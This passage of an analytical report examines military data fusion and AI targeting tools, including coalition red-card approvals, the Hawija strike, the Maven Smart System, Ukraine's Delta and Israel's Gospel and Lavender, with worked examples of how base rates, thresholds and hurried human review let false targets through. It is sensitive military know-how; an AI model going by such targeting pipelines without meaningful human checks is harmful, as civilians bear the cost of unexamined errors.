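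The drawback is that covariance intersection handles independent confirmation the same way as a repeat of the same report. Combining two independent estimates with equal errors of 100 metres should reduce the error to 71 metres, but for position along a single line, covariance intersection leaves it at 100. If one estimate is better in every direction, the method keeps that one and ignores the other. It works well when the estimates have different weaknesses. If one radar has an error of 50 metres north to south and 500 east to west, and another has the reverse, covariance intersection reduces the error to about 70 metres in both directions, while full independence would justify about 50.

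A version of the method for probabilities averages in a similar way, so the two allies' estimates of 50 per cent stay at 50 when combined. If the allies had seen the contact independently, the correct figure would be 80 per cent, and the headquarters would be underrating the threat. Underrating the threat would have been safer than overrating it for the Tornado, but it might not be for a ship with a missile on the way.

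Researchers have tried to recover some of the lost information. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method gives a tighter guarantee than covariance intersection for two estimates whose connection is unknown, though this need not hold for three or more. Funk and colleagues used partial knowledge of the connection. If errors in one quantity cannot be related to errors in another, the software can choose a separate ω for each. In their simulation of 16 trackers following 20 targets, this reduced the average error by 33 per cent compared with the original method. Real coalitions usually have some partial knowledge, such as which two states have no common sensors, so keeping provenance records where possible and using covariance intersection for the rest looks better than relying on either alone.

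A single fusion centre that received all the raw data would avoid most of this. But it would be a single point of failure, as Forsling and colleagues note, and each state would have to hand over the data it protects most closely.

### Caveats, red cards and lawyers

Agreeing to share a map did not commit states to sharing authority over the forces on it. A national caveat is a limit that a state sets in advance on where its forces may operate in a coalition operation, what tasks they may perform or which weapons they may use. Germany, for instance, kept most of its troops in the calmer north of Afghanistan for years, regardless of what ISAF's commander might have preferred.

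Other decisions arise case by case, particularly in air campaigns. A "red card" holder is an officer who can refuse a mission on behalf of a nation. *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (Jacobsen and Saugmann, 2019) describes how the system works, based on interviews with Danes who had served in red card teams. A central American headquarters assigns targets to aircraft from different states, but the Danish team must approve a target before a Danish jet strikes it. By the 2010s, such a team routinely deployed with the jets. Legal and intelligence experts support the officer. According to a summary from Utrecht University, they must decide whether they are allowed to strike the target, whether they want to, and whether they can with the means available.

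Lawyers were involved before the bombing of Kosovo began. In *Legal Perspective from the EUCOM Targeting Cell*, Montgomery recalls joining one of the first meetings of the US planning group in July 1998, as deputy legal adviser at the American headquarters for Europe. He later served as the legal member of the group that reviewed all fixed targets. National advisers matter because one state's lawyer cannot clear a target for every ally, since allies may have ratified different treaties or may interpret the same rule differently.

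Many commanders experience this as friction. They have to match each target to a nationality as well as to an aircraft and a bomb, and a late refusal can let the target escape. NATO's 2011 Libya campaign is a common example. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Divining Intent Over Libya in Unified Protector* reports that the campaign's air commander, Ralph Jodice, described extensive discussions among the participants about targeting and intent over the first weeks and months. *Reflections on Operation Unified Protector* (2014) adds that the need for consensus normally limits how fast the alliance operates.

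The evidence from Libya is mixed. NATO accepted the no-fly mission on 24 March and took command of all air operations on 31 March, and *Reflections on Operation Unified Protector* describes the problem as too much haste, since formal planning began only after the members agreed to take over. The discussions also served a purpose, because the United Nations had authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, and reasonable governments could disagree about whether that covered, for example, a headquarters far from any fighting. It is also unfair to compare a coalition that has caveats with an imaginary one that has the same members and no caveats, because some of those members would not have taken part without them.

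### A second signature on the same intelligence

Defenders of red cards see them as independent checks, because an officer from another country, with different rules and no stake in the original plan, may catch what the planners missed. The best-documented test came in the later war against Islamic State in Iraq. Around midnight on 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija that the US-led coalition had been studying for six months. The explosives inside caused a far larger blast than anyone had predicted, killing at least 70 civilians.

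The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2025), a letter to parliament, sets out and responds to the findings of a commission of inquiry that reported in January 2025. The Dutch red card holders used their authority to ask the Americans to move the strike from 21:00 to just before midnight, when fewer people would be in the streets. The commission considered this careful. But the later hour could do little to protect people asleep in the surrounding houses, and the Dutch were in no position to find the central error, which was that intelligence services had failed to notice how much explosive the building held.

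The Dutch relied entirely on American intelligence. Because they had joined the coalition in a hurry and had not filled all the relevant posts, they could judge only in the last stages whether the coalition had followed the right procedures. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* adds that no Dutch military lawyer was there to advise the red card holder. The United States and its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, developed the targets. States outside that group flew missions on trust, without full access to the intelligence behind them.

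This is double counting again, this time of approvals rather than reports. The second approval drew on the same intelligence as the first, so it could add little about what was in the building, even though examination and approval by two states looks like stronger grounds than approval by one. It could add something about law, timing and national policy, where the Dutch did have their own views. A red card is therefore an independent check on only some questions, and a commander who treats it as confirmation of the facts is over-trusting a colleague, much as the officer on *Vincennes* did. A national officer who reviews an AI recommendation can end up in the same position if the system supplies the only evidence available.

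Better staffing might have helped, though the commission did not conclude that it would have changed the outcome. The commission later reopened its inquiry after a video of the damage, which the military had said was overwritten, was found at a base. The Dutch Ministry of Defence received an addendum in January 2026.

The Netherlands strengthened its team at the air operations headquarters from July 2015. When its F-16s returned to the campaign in 2018, the experts supporting the Dutch approving officer included a pilot, a legal adviser and an intelligence officer. Most allies could afford these modest additions. They enable a state to ask better questions about a target but do not give it its own satellites or informants. The ministry accepts that a country with limited intelligence will depend heavily on others in any broad coalition.

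## 2017 to 2024: From drone video to one map of the battlefield

The Dutch at Hawija had too little intelligence of their own, while their American allies collected more imagery than anyone could look at. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones filmed more video than trained analysts could watch, and some filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Satellites add still more imagery. In 2022 an executive at the satellite imaging company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's pictures.

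*Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) gives the example of five people who watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, later said that before AI, analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

### From a white dot to a targeting system

Cukor proposed using AI to search the video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the subject, describes the first demonstration. A colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, worried about falling behind China. He approved Project Maven in April 2017 and wanted AI in the field by the end of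 the year.

The team met the deadline, but the special operations troops in Somalia who received the software found it useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them find some uses for it. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong.

Google was an early supplier, but its employees protested in 2018 when they learned of the work, and the company let its contract lapse the following year. Cukor had hoped that Google would build what Manson calls "a kind of Google Earth for war", a map on which an officer could click on the AI's white dot and get coordinates for a strike. He took the idea to Palantir instead, whose prototype became the Maven Smart System (MSS). A tool for watching video had become one for choosing targets, so a false detection could now do much more harm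 than waste an analyst's time.

### How MSS builds the picture

Suppose a satellite photographs a truck at the edge of a wood at 9:10 a.m. The truck may be carrying a rocket launcher.

The photograph is one of many data feeds. At US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, MSS drew on 179 sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. The sources include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. Several feeds may carry the same report, which can lead to double counting.

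A computer-vision model then scans the photograph. Its developers trained it on images in which people had labelled the objects, perhaps 10,000 images for a single algorithm, according to The Economist's *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book. Such models typically draw a box around the object and give it a label, such as "launcher", and a score for how well it matches what the model learned. Someone has to set the threshold score above which the software shows the box. A lower threshold finds more launchers but also mistakes more timber lorries for launchers. The score is easy to misread, because 0.8 does not mean "right eight times in ten" unless someone has checked the scores against what was really there.

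In MSS the truck appears inside a yellow box, and an analyst can accept or reject the label. CSIS writes that the system makes this review quick and straightforward, which also makes it easier to approve a label without judging it. One officer told Manson that he rapidly agreed with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

Next, the software stores the truck as a record in a common data model, a shared set of definitions for vehicles, units, places and the relationships between them. The record lists the truck's type, position, time and source in the same form whatever the photograph's format, so the software can link it to a radio signal from the same wood. Before this, analysts made such links by hand. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report from the audit agency of the US Congress, calls the old method the "swivel chair", because analysts read data from several screens and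 typed them into another system. With a common model, an officer can search for every launcher seen within 40 kilometres of a bridge in the last six hours. The model also limits what staff can record. If it has no field for uncertainty, the record won't show that the analyst was unsure.

The record then becomes a symbol on the map. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) explains that MSS restricts the data and adjusts the display according to each user's role and clearance, which helped NATO members take part in an exercise in 2023. This is much better than the guards and retyping used in Afghanistan, though allies may still see different maps.

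When an officer selects the truck as a target, the software lists the aircraft and artillery that could hit it and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The officer sends the request up the chain of command, someone approves it, and the order goes to the firing unit. Afterwards the staff use the same screen to examine the damage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that this process used to take eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right". The ranking is no evidence that the truck is a launcher, but by this stage the staff may have stopped checking.

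Language models came last. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's model, Claude, to classified networks. Manson explains that language models speed up the steps around target detection but do not find the targets in the imagery. Users can question the system in ordinary English, and a former Maven technology chief told her that a language model can absorb thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. An anonymous official credited the language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed. GZERO Media (2026) reports an increase from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, and Manson's concern that staff are losing the ability to cross-check at that pace. A fluent summary of 3,000 detections also hides which ones an analyst accepted without examination.

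### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence for MSS comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began in 2020. A general in the corps told a conference that it started as an artillery exercise (MeriTalk, 2024). The corps wanted software to search images of wide areas, identify potential targets and pass them digitally to whoever would shoot. Troops progressed from simple simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers sat beside them and released a new version of the software about every 90 days.

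Probasco interviewed participants between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one of the development exercises. She reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using MSS matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell was supported by more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in American military history.

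This result is impressive and probably real, but it measures labour and throughput. Probasco's paper does not define "performance", give the number of targets, or report an accuracy rate for either cell. She set out to explain how the Army and its contractors built the system, and she left out operational details because US forces were still using it. The programme had hired a company to test the algorithms continuously, so accuracy figures presumably exist.

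The head count is also hard to interpret. The 2,000 seem to include everyone who supported the 2003 Iraq cell, while the 20 exclude the engineers on hand and the staff of at least 21 companies that wrote the software. The exercise cell was also aiming at practice targets, while the Iraq cell was looking for people who were trying to hide. Later publications add no independent support. CSIS quotes Probasco's passage, and a 2026 summary from CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published her paper, cites it as the source.

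Other published results have the same emphasis. Central Command told GAO that the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours had increased tenfold. The 18th Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day during a real operation and thought that more advanced AI could raise this to 5,000. Army leaders hoped that units using MSS would make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If all 20 people in the cell worked only on these decisions, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That is slightly more than the Patriot crew had in 2003, but the pace would continue for hours.

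### What the accuracy figures mean

The published accuracy figures are old, and most come without an exact definition of what they measure. According to figures that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the corps's own analysts. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the success rate of some models fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. CSIS writes that MSS has "improved dramatically" since the Scarlet Dragon assessment, which is very likely given the progress of computer vision, but it gives no newer accuracy figure.

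A newer figure would not be enough by itself, because software that is "90 per cent accurate" can still produce a list of targets that is mostly wrong. In an invented example, an area contains 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them launchers. The software detects 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 9,900 vehicles. It therefore flags 90 launchers and 198 other vehicles, so only 31 per cent of its 288 flags are right.

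The software in this example classified 9,792 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 98 per cent. Software that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent. Launchers are so rare that false flags outnumber correct ones, even though the software detects most launchers and misclassifies few harmless vehicles. Patriot's record in 2003 looked good per sortie but bad per engagement for much the same reason.

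The human reviewer is supposed to correct this. Suppose a careful reviewer spends two minutes on each flag and compares the image with a second source, such as an earlier picture or a radar scan. She rejects nine in ten of the false alarms but also mistakenly rejects one in ten of the launchers. A hurried reviewer spends five seconds on each flag, accepts all the launchers and rejects only one in ten of the false alarms.

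| Review | Launchers kept | False alarms kept | Share of the list that is right | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 198 | 31% | – |
| Hurried | 90 | 178 | 34% | 24 minutes |
| Careful | 81 | 20 | 80% | 9.6 hours |

A human has reviewed every item on both lists. The hurried review adds three percentage points and a person's approval. The careful review improves the list far more, but it loses nine launchers that might later fire, and it takes most of a day. A commander under rocket attack could reasonably object to that. However, 20 analysts could do the careful review in about half an hour, so how much checking a headquarters can do depends partly on whether it uses the labour that MSS saves for checking or for more targets. Neither reviewer finds the ten launchers that the software missed, because both look only at vehicles that it marked with a box.

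The share of flags that are correct also depends on the location. If 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, as they might be in an assembly area behind the front, the same software would produce 900 correct flags and 180 false ones, so 83 per cent of its flags would be correct before anyone reviewed them. An analyst who learned to trust the software there would trust it far too much on a civilian motorway.

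### How the picture goes wrong

A correct detection can go out of date. The truck by the wood was correctly identified as a launcher at 09:10, but it drove away at 09:30. Its symbol will stay on the map until new data or a timer removes it. Staff expect vehicles to move, but people tend not to recheck a building once they have classified it, so a record that was right five years ago can look as reliable as one from this morning. A date beside the symbol helps only if a busy officer reads it, and officers on *Vincennes* did not read the altitude readout.

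Uncertainty also tends to disappear as information moves between steps. The detection model may have given the truck a score of 0.55, just above the threshold. The analyst accepted it, the map showed a red symbol, and the weapon-pairing software treated the symbol as a target like any other. Nobody decided to drop the score, but each step needed a yes or no from the one before it. Well-designed software would carry the score forward, but a commander with 300 symbols on her screen cannot weigh 300 probabilities, so designers have to choose which uncertainties to show her.

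Unfamiliar conditions have caused the best-documented failures. When the 18th Airborne Corps began helping Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms were not adapted to snow or tanks, and they had trouble with wrecked Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. Bateman and Manson describe staff collecting new satellite images and telephoning Microsoft and Amazon to get algorithms retrained overnight. Soldiers in Scarlet Dragon noticed a similar drop in accuracy when the weather changed. Some operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall, which Probasco calls "justified skepticism". This is about the best example of calibrated trust in the published record of MSS. But these users worked with the system constantly and had its engineers in the room, and an allied officer who receives the finished picture in another country would find it much harder to notice that an algorithm had got worse.

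An enemy can create unfamiliar conditions deliberately. If he knows that the software identifies launchers by their outline, he can build a plywood launcher or cover a real one with a tarpaulin. A decoy attracts a missile and may also make the staff trust the software less. Combining different kinds of sensor partly protects against this, since plywood gives off no engine heat or radio signals, but an enemy who knows how the sensors are combined can add a heater and a transmitter. Human analysts also mistake decoys for real targets, but an algorithm may make the same mistake everywhere it is used.

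Failures are hardest to see where the map is empty. An empty patch can mean that a sensor searched the area and found nothing, that the software missed what was there, that clouds blocked the view, that no sensor has passed over for two days, or that the user lacks the clearance to see the symbol. These cases look alike unless the map shows where and when someone last searched. Civilians are especially at risk from such omissions, because a programme built to find weapons will have put far more effort into labelling launchers than clinics. A planner who sees no protected site near a target may conclude that there is none, when one exists but nobody has entered it in the database.

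### CJADC2 and its auditors

MSS was also supposed to serve a larger plan. In 2019 the Pentagon set out to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of all its services, and in 2023 it added allies and renamed the effort Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). A senior Air Force official told GAO that the original slogan, "every sensor to every shooter", is now widely seen as unrealistic and unhelpful. CJADC2 is a concept and not a system, so each service and regional command buys its own equipment and is expected to make it fit the concept.

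In February 2024 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2 but declined to say what this included (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). In May, Palantir received a five-year contract worth $480 million to extend MSS from a limited group of operators to thousands of users at five major commands. In October a Pentagon team listed 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform, including tracking targets, generating courses of action and sharing data with allies.

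After interviewing officials from all 11 combatant commands, GAO reported in April 2025 that the list of functions was an improvement but that the Pentagon still had no framework for deciding which investments served CJADC2 or for measuring progress. Several commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2. Units that ran successful experiments, including the 18th Airborne Corps, had few ways to share what they had learned, so other units risked solving the same problems again.

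A framework might not have helped. Probasco attributes much of the corps's success to its freedom to change direction instead of following a fixed plan, and Pentagon-wide frameworks do not usually increase that freedom. But the corps's commander, General Michael Kurilla, held the developers to a measurable goal, the efficiency of targeting. GAO was asking for measurable goals across the Pentagon, which seems compatible with letting units choose how to reach them. Ideally, the goals would also cover how often the picture is wrong.

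GAO's findings about allies are harder to answer. Its auditors heard that a secret database essential to cooperation between the United States, Britain and Australia carried a marking that barred all foreigners, including the British and the Australians. Officials also found such markings difficult to change, even when they were too strict. Even if the United States has agreements to share data with both Australia and Japan, it cannot put them on the same network unless they have also agreed to share with each other. The leaders of CJADC2 told GAO that solving such problems was beyond their purview.

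The Pentagon accepted two of GAO's three recommendations and part of the other, which asked for a framework. GAO still listed all three as open in early 2026. By then the Pentagon was reducing the number of separate systems more simply, by putting more users on MSS, and in March 2026 it made MSS a permanent budgeted programme. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports the AI chief's estimate that MSS has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. By September more than 100,000 people were using it, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

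Having one system reduces the swivel-chair work but increases dependence on its suppliers, and officials had already told GAO they were worried about "vendor lock". In 2026, for example, Anthropic, which supplied the language model in MSS, refused to let the Pentagon drop contract terms against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, although it had no other language model ready in MSS. A federal judge permanently blocked that designation in August (Prior, 2026, *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir*).

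Training has had to catch up with the number of users. The soldiers who learned when to switch off a failing algorithm had spent months working beside its developers. In early 2026, instructors were preparing a standard eight-hour operator course, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, published by the U.S. Army.

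## 2022 to 2025: Decision-support software in Ukraine and Gaza

Ukraine and Israel were using decision-support software every day in major wars while American soldiers were testing Maven in exercises. People across NATO came to admire Delta, Ukraine's shared digital map of the battlefield. Gospel and Lavender, which Israel used to find targets in Gaza, became the usual examples of how not to use AI in war. There is less public evidence about all three systems than their reputations suggest.

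### Delta, a map that names its sources

A volunteer group called Aerorozvidka began building Delta in 2016 for soldiers fighting in eastern Ukraine. A NATO trust fund supported its development, according to Janes. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* reports that the Ukrainian defence ministry took over the system in 2023.

A drone crew that sees a Russian howitzer can enter it in Delta from a tablet. Staff at eight situational awareness centres, in cities along the front, combine such entries with satellite images, fixed cameras, ground sensors and reports from reconnaissance units. The Odessa Journal also lists radio intercepts and NATO data as sources. Civilians can report Russian movements through a government chatbot, eVorog, though frightened civilians may well mistake one vehicle for another.

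Every object on the map comes with a classification, an image and details of its source, and users can contact whoever reported it. An artillery officer who doubts a howitzer's position can ask the crew that reported it whether it has moved. If two symbols lead back to the same crew, he knows he has one observation, not two. Coalition networks often lose this information when a report is cleared for release.

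The centres cannot examine everything closely. Military personnel enter more than 600,000 enemy objects a month, which would give each centre a new one about every 35 seconds, day and night. With 50 people always on shift, each person could spend about half an hour per object, and with five, about three minutes. Much of the checking probably falls to the person about to act on the report. Delta never deletes data, which helps analysts follow the war over time but means users need to check how old an entry is.

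AI plays a smaller part in Delta than the system's reputation might suggest. The ministry's Avengers software searches drone and camera video for Russian equipment. In September 2024 it was detecting about 12,000 items a week, less than a tenth of the number people were entering. CSIS writes that Avengers can distinguish decoys from real targets, but gives no error rate.

Delta's developers built it to NATO standards and tested it repeatedly at CWIX, the alliance's annual interoperability exercise. The Ukrainian team tested one standard in each of its first three years at the exercise, four in 2023 and five in 2024. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Battlefield Innovation* (2024) describes how three representatives of the ministry took part that year. Delta has exchanged a full operational picture with allied systems and sent data to Poland's artillery control system, TOPAZ. NATO itself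 has not adopted Delta, a spokesperson told Janes. Ukrinform's *NATO member mulling export of Ukraine’s DELTA battlefield awareness system* reports that one member state has asked about acquiring it.

Delta's use has kept growing. UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian government, reports that the government introduced Delta at all levels of the defence forces in August 2025 and that the system carries more than 150,000 simultaneous video streams. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) still lists it among the systems Ukraine is using.

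Independent evidence of Delta's effect on the fighting is weak. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Deploys Delta Situational Awareness System Across All Defense Units* reports that Rustem Umerov, then Ukraine's defence minister, credited it with the destruction of more than $15 billion of Russian equipment. The ministry could perhaps count the destroyed vehicles that had appeared on the map, but not how many Ukraine would have hit without Delta, especially as it was also acquiring Western artillery, Starlink terminals and huge numbers of drones. CSIS drew partly on conversations with Delta's developers, so its account is not fully independent. The NATO tests show that Delta can exchange data, but not that officers make better decisions with it. Soldiers' heavy use of Delta is probably the best evidence, because people under fire tend to abandon software that wastes their time. A ministry survey found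 that it was among the three most-used combat systems.

### Software for buildings and software for people

Israel's military was short of targets in Gaza. RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI* explains that it had set up a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts to build a "bank" of targets before any war. The AI system Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) speeds up this work. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) traces it to Unit 8200, the signals intelligence branch. Gospel suggests physical targets, such as buildings, tunnels and launch sites. Its image recognition can pick out slight changes in years of satellite pictures, such as disturbed soil where Hamas may have buried a launcher. A former military leader told the Washington Post that this reduced a week's work to 30 minutes.

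According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, the Lavender system gives almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. It learns the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and looks for them in everyone else. Belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant raises a person's score, as does frequently changing phones or addresses. The Jerusalem Post reports that three people described similar scoring to the Washington Post.

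Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one military AI system often does not apply to another. Gospel and Lavender are a good example. If Gospel flags a field as hiding a launcher, an analyst can compare other images or send a drone. An analyst cannot use a photograph to check whether a man belongs to Hamas's armed wing, and Lavender's users did not agree on what counted as belonging. One asked whether it included someone who helps Hamas without drawing a salary. Another said that the training data included civil defence workers, which would teach the software to look for people who communicate like those workers. A militant may also give his phone to his brother, who then gets the militant's score.

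The Israeli military used the tools together. The Jerusalem Post describes Gospel as an umbrella system that also took in estimates from other algorithms. Human Rights Watch (2024) examines two further tools. One monitors evacuations. The other, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, according to +972 Magazine. If the man had been marked by mistake, a strike could destroy the house and kill everyone in it.

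### Twenty seconds, and the denials

About two weeks into the war, +972 Magazine reports, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers act on Lavender's selections without examining the underlying intelligence. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. A senior officer, "B.", who felt he had "zero added value as a human", recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, enough to hear whether the voice was a man's, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

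The widely repeated error rate of 10 per cent came from one sample at one threshold, though it is often treated as a fixed property of the software. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold." In an invented example, a list of 10,000 people is 90 per cent right, and a lower threshold adds another 10,000, of whom 60 per cent are militants. The longer list is 75 per cent right and wrongly includes 5,000 people, up from 1,000. Officers who remembered the original check would still think the error rate was 10 per cent. The staff had checked for affiliation with Hamas, which runs ministries and a police force as well as an armed wing, so the share of militants may have been below 90 per cent from the start.

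The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". A longer statement by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, says that neither tool can be the sole basis for a target. According to the statement, an analyst must examine the evidence independently and an intelligence officer must approve the target. A commander then decides on the strike after assessing the expected harm to civilians in that case.

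The IDF's denial that Lavender predicts anything is hard to believe. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described software that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. The IDF's and the officers' accounts of the review conflict less directly, because the IDF describes what its procedures require while the officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

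Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'* summarises a December 2024 Washington Post investigation that drew on more than a dozen people familiar with the system. Before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. Officers later disagreed over whether the software's recommendations received enough scrutiny. Commanders often could not tell from intelligence reports whether a finding came from a person or from AI, and one former official doubted that the people writing the reports always knew. An internal audit found that the software could not distinguish between "watermelon" meaning a bomb and "watermelon" meaning the fruit. The IDF told the Post that its tools had reduced harm to civilians and made the process more accurate.

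Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin read the Post's account as correcting the earlier one. They write in a footnote that the reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. They are probably right to emphasise the commanders, but this does not refute B.'s figure of 20 seconds. An officer may take only 20 seconds because his commanders have accepted the confidence level and asked him to check nothing else.

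### Biased officers or permissive orders?

An officer can approve a bad target quickly without automation bias if his superiors have decided how many mistakes they will tolerate. Much of the commentary on Lavender nevertheless attributes the reported 20-second target reviews to automation bias.

The published testimony points mostly to the superiors. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, within hours of the Hamas attack, a senior command authorised mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians, according to Ynet and Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024), both citing the New York Times. The authorisation came about two weeks before the sweeping approval of Lavender, so officers' deference to Lavender can hardly explain it. The conflict monitor Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, according to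 its *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. Those deaths do not show how often Lavender was wrong, because a strike under the new rules could kill 15 bystanders even when the target was a militant.

The check that B. described also could not catch the important errors. If Lavender had marked a militant's brother, even an alert and sceptical officer who followed the protocol would have confirmed that he was male and approved him as a target. The officers knew this. One said that they treated mistakes "statistically", and another defended the practice because a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time. They did not believe that the machine was always right, though they may have been morally and legally wrong.

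A lack of time does not fully explain the practice either. B. handled dozens of targets a day, and 60 checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes, though he presumably had other duties. A hundred analysts working ten hours a day could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 people in less than three weeks. The army would have had to strike more slowly, which its commanders evidently did not want, since B. recalled them shouting for more targets.

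There is some evidence of automation bias too. B. said that officers checked for mistakes at first and stopped once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time, which is how complacency usually develops. He also trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the hurried reviews to automation bias, pressure for quantity and fatigue. It also repeats +972 Magazine's claim that the army stopped assessing damage after strikes on junior militants. If so, the army was not collecting the evidence that could have shown its trust was misplaced. The bias may have affected the institution, which generalised from one sample, much more than the officer at the screen.

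*Beyond The Headlines* (2024) argues that descriptions of an AI "factory" for assassinations rest partly on a misunderstanding of how militaries work. The objection is partly fair, because an analyst's approval is only one step towards a strike. But later steps offer little protection if they reuse the same intelligence or apply a fixed limit on civilian deaths.

If officers were biased toward trusting the software, the army could train them to question it, show them the evidence behind each score and insert known false targets to see which officers catch them. This would not help much if the officers were under orders to approve. The army would then need to change the score threshold, the limit on civilian harm and the required check, measure the error rate again whenever the threshold changes, and hold the commanders who set these rules responsible for the results. Stricter rules would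 still achieve little if officers approved targets without properly doing the required check.

The IDF's own records could probably settle the question:

| What to look for | Sign of biased officers | Sign of commanders' rules |
|---|---|---|
| The check that orders required | Officers skipped it | Officers did it, and it was minimal |
| Targets of the same rank that people had nominated | Officers reviewed them more carefully | Officers gave them the same few seconds |
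| Evidence against the score | Officers saw it and approved anyway | Nobody asked officers to open the file |
| Timing | Review grew shorter gradually as confidence grew | Review changed when the orders did |

The comparison with human nominations would be especially informative. If commanders did not know which findings came from AI, they could not have deferred to them because a machine produced them, though their judgement may have been flawed in other ways. RUSI notes that outsiders cannot verify the competing claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

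### What allied forces learned

CSIS concludes from Delta's origins that the Pentagon should start with one useful application and expand from there, instead of designing a complete network from the top as CJADC2 tried to do. Delta had more than 30 releases in 2022 alone. The approach has drawbacks. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* finds that Ukraine concentrated on immediate tactical solutions to the detriment of a coherent strategy. Delta also relies on servers abroad and on Starlink. One country fighting for survival can put everything on a single map more easily than an alliance whose members each decide what to share, so allies can copy Delta's record of sources more readily than the political conditions behind its shared map.

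Many of the same armed forces learned from Gaza that human approval of every target guarantees very little. The comparison with Ukraine is not entirely fair, since howitzers near a front line are much easier to find than militants among two million civilians, and Delta has no published error rate either. But the problem is particularly serious for a coalition, because a target can reach an ally marked only "confirmed", without the first state's threshold, definition of a militant or limit on civilian deaths. The Dutch red card holders at Hawija could see when a strike would take place and ask for a later hour. An officer in their position who receives a target from software like Lavender would also need to know the score, the threshold that day, when someone last measured the errors at that threshold, and what the previous reviewer had checked.

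## 2023 to 2026: Software that drafts plans and allocates resources

After a force finds a launcher, someone still has to choose an aircraft and a weapon, find the fuel, plan a route and decide which other task will have to wait. The Maven Smart System (MSS) already ranks the units that could hit a given target. Around 2023, companies also began offering software that drafts the whole plan.

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, describe early products that worked like an all-purpose "battle buddy". An officer could use the same program to identify an enemy unit, analyse intelligence, suggest courses of action and send commands to a drone. The researchers found the demonstrations impressive but expected officers to use such products for tasks nobody had tested them on.

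### From the commander's intent to a ranked list

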